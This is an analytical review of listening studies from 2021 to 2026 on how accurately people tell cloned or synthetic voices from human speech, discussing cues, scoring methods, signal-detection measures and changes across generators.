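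Still, vague impressions contain some information. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 Americans to mark any part of a recording that sounded artificial and then rate the voice. The listeners rated synthetic voices as more mechanical and less expressive than human ones, but marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, compared with 3.6% of the speech in fully human clips. These figures are shares of the recording, so they are not comparable with accuracy in tests where people answer "synthetic" or "human". Marks were about 2.3 times as common in synthetic speech, so a mark is only weak evidence that speech is synthetic, and listeners seldom made one.

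In the recordings that had synthetic passages spliced into human speech, the listeners marked 29% of the synthetic speech, perhaps because they could compare it with the real voice. They also marked 11% of the human speech in these recordings, so they were more suspicious overall and only slightly better at telling the two apart.

Citing earlier studies, including that of Warren and colleagues, Erscoi and Kinnunen say that listeners rely on outdated signs such as robotic prosody and abnormal pauses. Their own results point to another problem, which is that people can notice something odd without acting on it. Some of the listeners in 2024 noticed flaws in synthetic clips but blamed the distortion on a filter or a bad recording, or thought that an unemotional delivery was normal for a news reporter.

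When people act on an impression of roughness, they can catch synthetic speech that software misses. Warren and colleagues ran four automated detectors on the clips their listeners had judged. On the 1,700 synthetic and 1,700 human clips from one collection, the listeners' majority verdict missed 553 of the synthetic clips and wrongly flagged 248 of the human ones. The detectors, on average, missed 276 and wrongly flagged 483. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, 76% for people and 78% for detectors, but people more often mistook synthetic clips for human ones, while detectors more often made the opposite error. Listeners most often described the synthetic clips that only they caught as robotic or poor in quality, the kinds of flaws that newer generators have reduced most.

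### Accents, breaths and background noise

Many of the listeners in 2024 believed that computers couldn't produce convincing accents. This was already false of the clips they were judging, and it led some of them to mistake synthetic speech for human speech. One participant who relied on this rule began to doubt it when they heard an Irish voice, but still answered "human". Participants in the newsreader test instead treated accents as a sign of a fake.

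The Spanish listeners used accents more successfully. They mentioned a speaker's regional variety six times and were right every time. One noticed that a celebrity who speaks Andalusian Spanish was speaking Castilian in the clip. An accent alone is little help in judging whether a voice is synthetic, but the wrong accent for a known person is suspicious, and cloning systems still tend to lose regional features.

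Six correct answers are not much evidence, however. Spanish listeners were right about 74% of the time on Spanish interviews. At that rate, six correct answers in a row would happen about 17% of the time even if the accent had not helped.

The Spanish group also mentioned consonants 13 times, most often "s", and gave the right answer in 11 of those cases. Eight of the 13 clips were human, and listeners got all eight right, but they caught only three of the five synthetic ones. The comments came from only five people, in a group where 39% had some training in linguistics. San Segundo and colleagues think this kind of detail is worth attending to, provided the listener is good at hearing it. They may be right, but in these 13 cases listeners identified human voices more reliably than synthetic ones.

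Breathing makes up about 5% of the reasons listeners give in every group, whether the synthetic clips date from 2021 or from several years later. It was already a poor guide in the 2024 study, where people who mentioned breathing or mouth noises in a synthetic clip were wrong more often than right. One participant heard breathing and wrongly answered "human", and another wrongly took the absence of breath as a sign of a computer. Since then, generators trained on less tidy recordings have learned to produce breaths, so the sign is probably even less reliable now, though people still use it at about the same rate.

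Listeners may take background noise as a sign of either human or synthetic speech. In the 2024 study, one person heard laughter behind the speaker and concluded that the recording was live, while another thought the noise in a clip was computer static. San Segundo and colleagues found that listeners mentioned background noise five times and correctly identified a human clip each time. Two listeners who noticed a pop in the microphone were also right.

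The way the researchers obtained the clips may explain these successes. They cut the human clips from real interviews, while software generated the clones without a room or a microphone. A deceptive caller could add room and microphone sounds afterwards. Erscoi and Kinnunen mixed everyday background sound into every clip, human and synthetic, so listeners could not use its presence to tell the two apart.

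### Hesitation and smoothness

Bhatti and colleagues gave listeners an even harder test of hesitation. They scripted the openings of four scam calls, supposedly from a bank, a tax office, a lottery and a game show, with "uh", "um" and repeated words. Two American men recorded two scripts each, once calmly and once urgently. Two synthetic voices from Play.ht, a commercial speech service, delivered the same scripts in both styles. That made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half of them synthetic.

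The 22 listeners were correct 37.5% of the time, and their d' was close to 0. They treated fillers, pauses and stumbles as proof of a human. "He faltered in the speech at least once," one explained. They also treated smoothness as proof of a machine and objected to voices that were "too crisp" or "too flawless". For one bank script, 16 of the 22 thought the calm synthetic version was human and 15 thought the urgent human version was synthetic, although both contained the same "uh" and "um".

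Because the researchers put identical fillers into both kinds of clip, the likelihood ratio of a filler was about 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people rely on fillers, but it can't show how often fillers occur in real scam calls. It also doesn't show that people rely on them more than they used to. Hesitation accounts for 33% of the reasons here and only 4% in the 2024 study, but every script here had fillers, and the researchers' instructions suggested pauses as something to comment on.

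Listeners also often went by emotion, and the clip-by-clip results suggest that it made one of the synthetic voices more convincing. For both the tax and lottery scripts, the most common answer was "AI" when this voice read calmly and "human" when it read urgently. The other synthetic voice passed as human in either style. Urgency helped the human speakers much less. For two of their four urgent clips, most listeners who chose either "human" or "AI" chose "AI". With so few clips this is only a hint, but it could matter for scam calls, because scammers already have other reasons to sound urgent.

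Bhatti and colleagues describe an accuracy of 37.5% as significantly below chance. This overstates the result because they counted "unsure" answers as wrong. The clip-by-clip figures imply that people chose "unsure" between 40 and 70 times out of 352. Without those answers, accuracy would be between 42% and 47%.

The choice of speakers may explain the rest of the shortfall. One man recorded half of the human clips, and none of his clips had "human" as the outright most common answer. If he had an unusually even voice, a different volunteer could have changed the score by several points. The "unsure" button affects the d' near 0 less, because d' depends only on how often listeners answered "AI" to each kind of clip. It supports the more modest conclusion that these listeners could not tell these voices apart.

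More spontaneous speech doesn't reliably make clones easier to detect. Spanish listeners caught 71% of cloned Spanish interviews but only 51% of cloned Spanish audiobooks, as one would expect if natural hesitation is hard to imitate. Japanese listeners showed the opposite pattern with Japanese speech, catching 49% of the cloned interviews and 65% of the audiobooks. San Segundo and colleagues suggest that the Japanese interview clones may have been better than expected. Their listeners also associated both fluency and disfluency with human speech, so either could make a clone seem human.

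### How a sign reverses

Hesitation could mislead listeners, as missing breaths might on a bad telephone line, if fraudsters used it more than ordinary callers do. In an invented example, 30% of real bank employees hesitate in their opening sentences, which they have said many times before, while fraudsters write an "uh" into 60% of their synthetic calls. A listener who trusts hesitant callers and suspects fluent ones will flag 40% of the synthetic calls and 70% of the human ones. If the two kinds of call are equally common, that listener will be right only 35% of the time.

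Nobody has measured these rates in real calls, so we don't know whether hesitation has already reversed as a sign there. There is an incentive to make synthetic voices hesitate, because listeners trust voices that do. Knowing about the trick may not protect listeners much, since the participant who was reassured by a speaker who faltered also remarked that somebody could add breathing and background noise to AI speech "to trick people".

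Smooth speech can get people mistaken for AI when their jobs require them to sound polished. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* quotes a Bloomberg report about Jessica Lindsey, a call-centre worker whose customers often accuse her of being an AI. Many are already annoyed by the automated system that answered first, and they get angrier when she starts reading a script approved by her client, American Express. Scripted wording and an even delivery were once normal signs of a trained employee, but companies now also use synthetic voices for such calls, so the same signs can indicate either.

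Context adds to listeners' suspicion. One participant in Bhatti and colleagues' study was certain that a voice was AI because a bank would use AI for customer service. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* also reports that listeners' accuracy at recognising human clips in tests has fallen from 72.7% to 64.1% since 2021.

Some workers now change how they speak so that people don't mistake them for AI. Slashdot describes a fraud-prevention worker in Texas, under the pseudonym Sarah, who is mistaken for AI three or four times a month. She varies her inflection and tone, and she interrupts customers when they start to shout, because the AI systems she has dealt with let people finish.

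## How accurately people detect synthetic speech

Published figures for how accurately people detect synthetic speech range from near chance to above 70%. Gohsen and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that many studies report accuracy between 60% and 80%, while one with 3,002 participants reports between 50% and 60%, depending on nationality and language. Much of this spread arises because researchers have used different generators, cleaned up the clips to different degrees and asked listeners different questions. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a 2025 review that covers more than audio, also notes that studies are hard to compare because they use different measures.

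### Figures from older generators

In *Warning* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues tested 529 people in English or Mandarin. For each language, they used recordings of one woman reading sentences aloud and imitations of her voice made with VITS, the 2021 generator. People who heard one clip at a time correctly identified 73% of the synthetic clips and 68% of the human ones. Their overall accuracy was 70%, and the often-quoted 73% covers only the synthetic clips. When answers were weighted by the listener's confidence, hearing five synthetic examples beforehand raised scores by less than four points.

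Other participants heard the clips in pairs, with the woman and VITS speaking the same sentence, and correctly picked the synthetic one 86% of the time. Some of the improvement over single clips would occur in any paired test, since the single-clip d' of about 1.1 predicts 78% for pairs. The other eight points probably came from the matching sentences, which let people compare the two versions syllable by syllable, something a person answering the phone can't do.

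Individual listeners also missed flaws that the group could hear. When Mai and colleagues averaged all the listeners' answers to each clip, a synthetic clip ranked as more suspect than a human one about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for individual answers.

*As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers on faked media of all kinds, gives an average accuracy of 62% for audio, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 83%. It describes this as chance level because the range includes 50%, but the range also includes 80%. The audio estimate rests on only eight results, which vary too much to show whether listeners in general do better than guessing. The literature search ended in October 2024, so the average can't reflect later generators.

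### Clones of 220 speakers

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used far more voices and a better generator, ElevenLabs. They chose it because a political consultant's team had used it that January to imitate President Biden in calls to New Hampshire voters. They used recordings of 220 Americans reading sentences and answering open questions. They cloned each speaker's voice from the first two recordings, then used the clone to speak the words from that person's other recordings.

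Three hundred listeners then judged about 40 clips each, one at a time. They first heard two labelled examples each of human and cloned speech, but didn't know that half the test clips were synthetic. They correctly identified 67.4% of the human clips and 60.8% of the clones, or 64% overall, with a d' of about 0.7. Ability varied a good deal. About a fifth of the listeners got half or fewer of the clones right, and a tenth got half or fewer of the human clips right.

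Listeners did slightly better on longer clips. The clips averaged about five seconds, and the paper's statistical model implies that going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of clip length raised the odds of a correct answer by 17%. That would raise a listener's accuracy from 64% to about 68%.

Listeners also did better on unscripted speech. This makes the effect of length harder to isolate, because people tend to talk for longer when they answer a question than when they read out a sentence. Barrington and colleagues tried to separate the two factors with 25 new clips and 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted clips and 83% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. However, longer clips were still more often unscripted, and neither factor had a statistically reliable effect when the researchers analysed both together.

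Listeners may do better with unscripted speech partly because it makes real speakers easier to recognise as human. Every listener in the main test correctly identified the same six recordings, all human and five of them unscripted. These recordings contained background noise, mouth clicks and several hesitations. The clones of unscripted speech were generated from automatic transcripts, which may have left out some of the original "ums".

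### Why 80% is not a failure rate

In the same paper, a separate group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that any voice might be synthetic, so their answers don't measure how well people detect clones. When one clip was a real recording and the other a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs, which the abstract rounds to about 80%. The median was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for recordings of two people with similar voices.

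The 80% figure measures how closely the clones resemble their speakers, not how often they fool people. A listener can decide that both clips are of the same woman and still think that one of them sounds artificial. "Same" is arguably the right answer to a good clone, and a listener can answer "different" without noticing that either voice is synthetic. The first group, who were listening for clones, called 39% of them real, which is the relevant figure for how often clones go undetected.

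### Clips without breaths or noise

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) report the results closest to chance in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They compared recordings of 40 people with two kinds of synthetic voice from ElevenLabs. One was a clone of each person's voice, made from about four minutes of speech. The other was a generic voice that the software created to match a requested age, gender and accent. Each voice read one sentence, and each of the three experiments had 50 British listeners.

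The researchers removed background noise, breaths and other sounds from both the human and synthetic clips. They also avoided human recordings with obvious reading mistakes and regenerated synthetic clips that had audible flaws. They reasoned that someone trying to deceive people would also discard bad takes. That is fair for the synthetic clips, but genuine phone calls aren't edited to remove breaths. The experiments therefore test how well people can judge voice and delivery alone, and can't show whether a breath or a hesitation would have helped.

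The two results cited for the clones come from different experiments. When listeners heard only clones and human recordings, they judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the human voices to be human. In the experiment that added generic voices, the figures were 70% and 72%. Sensitivity was close to zero in both, with a d' of 0.10 and 0.13, and only the second was reliably above zero. Listeners in the first experiment had already heard every clip, because they rated it for trustworthiness, dominance and realness before classifying it. The generic voices were much easier to detect, and listeners judged only 41% of them human in one experiment and 39% in another.

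In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the same clones and human recordings to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each clip only once. The listeners scored 54%, with a d' of 0.20.

| Test | Synthetic voices | Human clips called human | Synthetic clips called synthetic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | VITS, one speaker per language | 68% | 73% | 70% |
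| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices only | ElevenLabs generic voices | 81% | 59% | 70% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | ElevenLabs clones | 62% | 42% | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, both kinds | ElevenLabs generic voices | 72% | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, both kinds | ElevenLabs clones | 72% | 30% | 51% |
| Ivory and colleagues | The same ElevenLabs clones | 56% | 51% | 54% |

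The last column does not show how much the listeners' tendency to answer "human" changed. In three tests of the same clones, listeners judged them human 49%, 58% and 70% of the time, but their ability to tell clones from people barely changed. Any one of those figures, if reported as the rate at which clones fool people, would mostly reflect how willing that group was to answer "human".

Accuracy also depends on which other voices listeners hear. Listeners recognised 81% of the 40 human recordings as human when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, but only 62% of the same recordings when the other voices were clones. Lavan and colleagues suspect that people second-guess themselves when nothing sounds obviously artificial.

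### Voices against faces

Ivory and colleagues also showed their participants 40 faces, half of them synthetic, for 2.75 seconds each, the average length of the voice clips. Accuracy was 65% and d' was 0.85. Participants who did well on faces were hardly more likely to do well on voices, since scores on one task accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. These results don't establish that synthetic voices in general are harder to detect than synthetic faces. The researchers didn't try to match the difficulty of the two tasks, and a different image generator could have made the synthetic faces harder to detect than the voices.

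The participants had little idea how badly they were doing on voices. They rated their confidence in judging voices at 3.8 out of 5, slightly higher than for faces. Their confidence somewhat predicted whether they were right about a face, but hardly at all for a voice.

People who said that they had paid attention to breathing were slightly more accurate, although Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths from these clips. Small traces of breath may have survived the editing, but Ivory and colleagues tested eight such attributes, so one could easily have appeared linked to accuracy by chance.

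### Marking the suspect parts

Erscoi and Kinnunen describe their listeners' detection of fully synthetic speech as below chance, referring to the 8.3% of that speech that the listeners marked as artificial. To score the marks, the researchers divided each recording into 0.2-second windows and counted a window as "synthetic" if it contained a mark and "real" if it didn't.

In the marking task, the proper baseline is how often listeners marked fully human recordings, which was 3.6%. Guessing doesn't give a 50% score here, because someone who marks nothing scores 100% on human speech and 0% on synthetic speech, and someone who marks a random 5% of each recording finds 5% of the synthetic speech. Comparing the 3.6% with the rate at which listeners marked synthetic speech gives a d' of about 0.4. That is poor, but higher than the d' of 0.10 that corresponds to the 52% accuracy Lavan and colleagues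 measured. The conversion to d' is rough because neighbouring windows aren't independent. Most of the generators in the marking task were also open-source systems, which may have been easier to detect.

Erscoi and Kinnunen also report that the group correctly classified none of the five fully synthetic clips. Their rule counted a clip as fully synthetic only if marks covered more than 70% of it, and it counted all five as partly synthetic. A listener who marks one odd vowel may well believe that the whole clip is fake, but the rule would still count that clip as partly synthetic.

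The rule had the opposite effect on clips in which synthetic passages interrupted human speech. Marking any part of such a clip, up to 70% of it, counted as classifying it correctly, and the group got eight out of ten right. By contrast, the lowest figure in the review by Gohsen and colleagues is 16%, from *Partial Fake Speech Attacks in the Real World Using Deepfake Audio* (Alali and Theodorakopoulos, 2025). Participants in that study could call a clip real, fake or partly fake. Guessing would give 33%, and a person who heard the splice but answered "fake" was presumably marked wrong.

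So 80% and 16% are not good evidence that one group was much better at detecting synthetic speech than the other. The rates for individual windows are more informative. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's mixed clips, listeners marked 29% of the synthetic speech and 11% of the human speech as synthetic, which gives a d' of about 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the unmixed clips. If anything, human speech in the same recording seems to help listeners detect synthetic speech.

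### Voices the listener knows

Most of these tests use strangers' voices, whereas many frauds depend on a voice the victim knows. Barrington and colleagues' matching test suggests that clones lose some of the speaker's identity, and a friend or relative should notice that loss more easily than a stranger.

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested whether people could tell real speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden from invented ones. In one experiment, with 1,006 participants, the invented speeches used a text-to-speech system adapted to the two presidents' voices. People were right 58% of the time when they read a transcript and 65% of the time when they heard the audio. Hearing two of the best-known voices in the United States added only about seven points to what people could work out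 from the words. The paper also reports 81% accuracy for audio, but in an experiment where voice actors imitated the presidents, so that figure does not measure how well people detect synthetic speech.

Barnekow and others, cited by Gohsen and colleagues, cloned a university professor's voice and played it to listeners familiar with the real one. The listeners recognised the clone as a clone 37% of the time. This figure doesn't show whether they did better or worse than guessing without knowing how often they also doubted the real professor. The five answer options, which included "no idea", also complicate the comparison.

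*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025) looked at closer relationships by cloning the voices of pairs of people who knew each other and having 47 of these participants and 47 strangers rate the voices. According to Lavan and colleagues, research of this kind has found that strangers rate clones as warmer and more competent than real recordings. Listeners who know the speaker rate a clone favourably only to the extent that it resembles the person. This fits the idea that friends hear shortcomings that strangers can't, but ratings of warmth don't measure whether listeners can tell that a voice is synthetic. How often parents would detect a clone of their own child is still unknown.

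### What moves the figure most

The answer options and the scoring affect measured accuracy the most, but these effects don't reflect differences in what people can hear. In the experiment by Mai and colleagues, they account for the difference between 70% and 86% with the same generator and speakers. They also contribute to very low figures such as Bhatti and colleagues' 37.5%.

The generator also affects accuracy, and the evidence for this is better controlled. Lavan and colleagues kept the company, the human recordings and the audio cleaning the same, and accuracy still fell from 70% for generic voices to 52% for clones. Knowing that speech came from ElevenLabs is therefore not enough to predict how accurately people will detect it. The number of systems in a test also matters. Listeners in Müller and Choong's 2026 game heard speech from 138 systems and still identified 71% of the synthetic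 clips.

Detection may depend as much on whether people know to listen for synthetic speech as on which generator produced it. In another of their experiments, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech. Participants expressed suspicion of 13.0% of the synthetic audio and 8.6% of the real audio. These rates can't be compared with an accuracy of 65%, because people may have doubts they don't write down, but they are probably closer to how often people become suspicious during an ordinary phone call.

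An obvious fake at the start of that experiment made people about six points more suspicious of real speeches across text, audio and video. Suspicion of fake speeches rose by a similar amount, but that increase could be due to chance. The wording of a warning may matter less than being asked to look for fakes. Erscoi and Kinnunen told some listeners that a malicious actor was targeting the platform and others that they were evaluating a promising technology. The two groups did about equally well, but both already knew they had to find synthetic passages.

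Clip preparation ranks below these factors, though that ranking is quite uncertain. Barrington and colleagues and Lavan and colleagues both used ElevenLabs' instant cloning, and their listeners scored 64% and 52%, respectively. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and noise from their clips, but this may not explain all of the twelve-point difference. Their clips were also about half as long and contained only sentences read aloud, and the two teams cloned voices from different amounts of speech. A better test would play the same clips with and without the editing.

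Clip length seems to matter least, at least over a few seconds. When listeners judged single clips of 2 to 11 seconds, Mai and colleagues found that accuracy rose by only 0.4 points per extra second, which could have been due to chance. They also mention an earlier study by Watson and others in which shorter clips were easier to identify. People might still detect a clone in a long conversation, but the longest clip available to Barrington and colleagues lasted 53 seconds, and their listeners could not ask the speaker questions.

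## How detection changed between 2021 and 2026

Most listening tests differ in so many ways that a score from 2021 and a lower one from 2026 can't show how fast detection changed. However, one listening game has been repeated. Nicolas Müller of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC put it online with two colleagues in 2021, and he and Choong ran it again for their May 2026 paper. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)*, a summary on the institute's website, presents the two rounds as a direct comparison across a four-year gap in speech generation.

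### How the game works

Anyone could play in a web browser without registering. Players gave their age, their computer skills on a scale from 1 to 5 and whether English was their native language. They then heard one English clip at a time, which they could replay as often as they liked, and answered "real" or "fake". After each clip, the game showed the correct answer and the answer given by an automated detector, which scored about 95% in both years. Players could stop at any time, and judged an average of 32 clips each in 2021 and 20 in 2026. At least one player in 2026 played 657 rounds.

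The game did not draw evenly on the generators. It kept a running score of how often players caught each one and gave it a weight:

weight = 1 - accuracy/(1 + ε)

ε is a small number that keeps the weight above zero even for a generator that players always catch. A generator that players catch 90% of the time gets a weight of about 0.1, and one they catch 60% of the time gets about 0.4, so the harder one comes up four times as often. This collects more data where the answer is least certain, but it also lowers the overall hit rate. With only those two generators, even sampling would give a hit rate of 75% and weighted sampling would give 66%. The published hit rates therefore count harder generators more heavily than an even average would.

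| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Generators | 13 | 138 |
| Synthetic clips called synthetic | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Human clips called human | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.8% | 68.7% |
| Sensitivity (d'), calculated from the rates | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Criterion (c), calculated from the rates | about 0 | -0.10 |

### Whether listeners only became more suspicious

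Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech about as well as before but trust real speech less. They call this a skepticism shift. They are wrong to treat the hit rate as a measure of hearing, because a more suspicious listener will catch more synthetic clips without hearing anything new.

The last two rows of the table separate how well listeners could detect synthetic speech (d') from how readily they called speech synthetic (c). In 2021, z was 0.61 for the hit rate of 72.9% and -0.60 for the false-alarm rate of 27.3%, which gives a d' of 1.21 and a c of almost exactly 0. In 2026, the z values were 0.56 and -0.36, which gives a d' of 0.92 and a c of -0.10.

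On these figures, players became both more suspicious and worse at telling synthetic speech from human speech, with a d' about a quarter lower. If d' had stayed at 1.21 and players had only become readier to answer "fake", flagging 35.9% of the human clips, z(hit rate) would have been 1.21 - 0.36 = 0.85, a hit rate of about 80%. They caught 71% of the synthetic clips.

A listener with the 2026 sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would get about 68% of each kind of clip right. So of the 8.6 points that players lost on human clips, roughly five correspond to the fall in sensitivity and three and a half to the greater readiness to answer "fake". On synthetic clips, the fall in sensitivity lowered the hit rate and the greater readiness to answer "fake" raised it, so it hardly changed.

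There is some reason to expect that players became more inclined to call a clip fake. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) cites earlier evidence that warnings about manipulated media may make people doubt authentic clips without helping them spot fakes, and such warnings were much more common in 2026 than in 2021. But even without a general loss of trust, players who wanted to keep catching fakes as the fakes improved would have had to lower their threshold, and so would have flagged more human speech.

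### What the pooled rates hide

Both d' values come from rates pooled across all players, and pooling can lower d' by itself. Anna and Ben, the two invented listeners with opposite leanings, each had a d' of 1.03. Their combined hit rate is 65% and their false-alarm rate 35%, which gives a d' of 0.77. If the players of 2026 differed more in their leanings than those of 2021, the pooled d' would have dropped even if they were just as good at detecting synthetic speech.

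This could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it, because the players of 2021 would all need to have had the same leaning, while those of 2026 were as far apart as Anna and Ben. Somebody could check this with the released data by calculating d' for each player who judged enough clips.

Both formulas assume that listeners' impressions of synthetic speech vary as much as their impressions of human speech. Pooling 138 generators of very uneven quality probably breaks that assumption by widening the range of impressions for synthetic speech. The game collected no confidence ratings, so nobody can test the assumption with its data.

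Müller and Choong give margins of error for accuracy of 0.7 points in 2021 and 0.5 in 2026, which are what one would expect if every judgment came from a different person. The true margins must be wider, since players contributed 20 or 30 judgments each, and a few contributed hundreds. The four-point fall in accuracy is still too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that better generators caused the fall, because several other things changed between the two rounds.

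### Different human recordings

The 2021 clips came from *ASVspoof 2019*, a database that Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) built to test automated detectors. Its human speech comes from 107 people reading English sentences in a hemi-anechoic chamber, a room lined to absorb echoes. The generators were trained on recordings from the same collection, so the human and synthetic clips shared speakers, reading style and a quiet background.

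In 2026 the clips of human speech came from at least three collections. *The LJ Speech Dataset* (Ito and Johnson, 2017) has about 24 hours of one woman reading from seven non-fiction books. Software cut the recordings at silences, so a clip doesn't always end where a sentence does, and earlier MP3 compression may have left audible traces. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) introduced the second collection, In-the-Wild, which has 20.7 hours of real speech by 58 politicians and celebrities. According to *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026), these clips vary widely in recording conditions, compression and background noise. The third, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), uses crowdsourced speech from many more speakers and acoustic settings than earlier editions had.

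People may have flagged more human clips in 2026 because those clips sounded stranger. Sun and colleagues note that both preconceptions and audio quality can shift listeners' answers, and the totals here would look the same either way. Audio quality could also have the opposite effect, since noise and mouth clicks sometimes persuade listeners that a recording is real. The choice of clips can make a difference this large. In tests by Lavan and colleagues, acceptance of the same human recordings varied by 19 points depending on which synthetic voices surrounded them.

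Developers often train generators on the audiobook reader's recordings, so her voice appeared in the game as both real and fake. Of the first 100 judgments in the released data, *human perception audio deepfake 2026* (2026), 25 concern human clips, and ten of those are recordings of her. Another 12 concern synthetic clips from generators with "ljspeech" in their names. A player who had just learned that a clip of her voice was fake might well call a real recording of her fake too. That would raise the false-alarm rate and lower d' even if no one had lost trust in real speech.

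A hundred judgments are far too few to measure such an effect, but the full dataset labels every human clip with its source, so the false-alarm rates for the different collections would be easy to compare. If players flagged the audiobook reader much more often than the politicians, the skepticism shift would look more like an artifact of the recordings.

The 2026 data can't fully replace the missing control, though. If Müller and Choong had included some of the human clips from 2021, they could have seen directly whether people had become more suspicious of the same recordings.

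### More synthetic clips and less practice

The paper states that each clip had a 50% chance of being human, but its results don't fit that. Accuracy was 71.2% on synthetic clips, 64.1% on human clips and 68.7% overall, which is possible only if about 65% of the clips were synthetic. A second calculation, from the number of judgments for the two hardest families of generators, gives nearly the same share.

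Because players got feedback, they could have noticed that "fake" was usually the right answer and given it more often. With a d' of 0.92 and 65% synthetic clips, a player trying to get the most correct answers would aim for a c of about -0.67. The actual c was -0.10, so even a slight adjustment to the imbalance could explain all of the apparent distrust. The share of synthetic clips in 2021 can't be worked out, because accuracy was almost the same on both kinds of clip.

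The effect of practice also differed. In 2026, players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% of the time after round 15. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Many players had left by then, and only 136 reached round 50. The rise therefore reflects learning, but part of it may come from weaker players leaving.

In 2021, accuracy among people who played at least 20 rounds rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to about 80%, where it stayed. Beginners seem to have started at much the same level in both years, although the 2021 figure leaves out everyone who gave up early. The biggest difference was that players in 2021 gained more from being told the answers.

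One likely reason is the increase in the number of speech generators. A typical player in 2026 heard about 13 synthetic clips drawn from 138 generators, and would seldom have heard the same generator twice. Players in 2021 had a better chance of learning how each one sounded, because there were only 13 generators and more rounds per player. So d' may have fallen partly because the game had become harder to learn. That would matter to anyone trying to memorise the signs of synthetic speech, but it would not mean that the voices sounded more human at first hearing.

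### Who played

Neither group of players was a representative sample of the public. They had chosen to play a game about spotting fakes, and the 2026 players were mostly young. Because the game was anonymous, nobody knows how many people played in both rounds. Players also used different headphones and loudspeakers.

In 2021, native English speakers were better at detecting synthetic speech, and accuracy declined with age. Müller and Choong found no clear sign of either pattern in 2026. People who rated their computer skills at 5 did slightly better, with a median accuracy of 72% compared with about 67% for everyone else. Native speakers' advantage may have faded because generators now make fewer errors of stress and pronunciation, which native speakers are best placed to notice. The change could also be due to a different mix of players.

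The lead author, Müller, has also consulted part-time on audio detection for Resemble AI since November 2024, according to his CV, and the 2026 paper lists the company as an affiliation. Resemble AI sells both generative AI and tools for detecting it, and the game included its voices. A finding that people struggle to detect commercial synthetic voices is good publicity for both businesses. There is no sign that this affected the results, and others can check them because every judgment was released, but a repeat by an unconnected group would be useful.

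### Older and newer generators

The 2026 round also provides a way to study the pace of change without comparing it with 2021. Everyone played the same game with the same human clips, so changes in the human recordings or in public attitudes can't explain differences between families of generators. The d' values below combine each family's hit rate with the overall false-alarm rate of 35.9%.

| Family | Examples | Synthetic clips called synthetic | Approximate d' |
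|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial services | ElevenLabs, Resemble AI | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Codec language models | VALL-E and Bark (2023) | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Tacotron 2 (2017) | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow-matching | CosyVoice (2024), F5-TTS (2025) | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| ASVspoof 5 attacks | Entries to a 2024 detection challenge | 85.9% | 1.44 |

The signs of synthesis did not fade steadily with time. People caught codec language models less often than sequence-to-sequence systems, which are about six years older. But they caught flow-matching systems, which are as recent as any in the table, slightly more often than the designs of 2017.

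The figure for commercial systems is the least secure. The paper's combined figures suggest that it rests on only about 1,000 judgments, compared with about 8,000 for codec language models. Still, its d' of 0.65 is close to the roughly 0.7 that Barrington and colleagues found for ElevenLabs clones in a very different test. Knowing that a system is commercial reveals little about its design, though. A company may do better because it has more recordings or takes more care over each release.

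ASVspoof 5 attacks were the easiest to catch, despite being recent. Their makers were trying to fool software, which doesn't require a voice that sounds good to people and may even make it sound worse. Wang, Delgado and colleagues report that contributors tested their attacks on stand-in detectors, and that some altered the sound specifically to confuse such programs. Similarly, when Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues asked 1,145 people to rate clips from the 2019 database, listeners easily recognised two of the systems that did well against automated detectors.

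Detection does not seem to have declined steadily, because some systems from 2024 are still easy to spot, while the best generator in the same 2019 test was already hard to tell from a person in single clips. Participants in that test imagined that they worked in a bank's call centre and rated each clip from 1 (certainly a machine) to 10 (certainly a person). The best generator, which combined a Tacotron-type model with a neural vocoder, was rated almost the same as the human speakers. A version that used the older Griffin-Lim method instead of the neural vocoder was much easier to spot. The instructions warned participants against flagging too many callers, but that applied to every system.

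All 13 generators in the 2021 game came from that database, so they were at least two years old when people played. The 2026 game included voices from 2025 alongside designs from 2017, so the two rounds can't be used to compare the generators of 2021 with those of 2026. The gap of 25 points between families in one year is also much larger than the change of 1.7 points between the totals.

### Why there is no single half-life

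The two totals are enough to calculate a half-life for the signs of synthetic speech, the time in which they lose half their usefulness. If d' fell from 1.21 to 0.92 in four years and kept shrinking by the same proportion, it would halve every ten years.

The half-life depends almost entirely on which generators are included. From the same starting d' of 1.21, it is about four and a half years for commercial services alone, six for codec language models, and 27 for flow-matching systems. For the ASVspoof 5 attacks, d' is higher than in 2021, so there is no half-life. A curve of this kind will also fit any two points, whether or not the decline follows such a curve.

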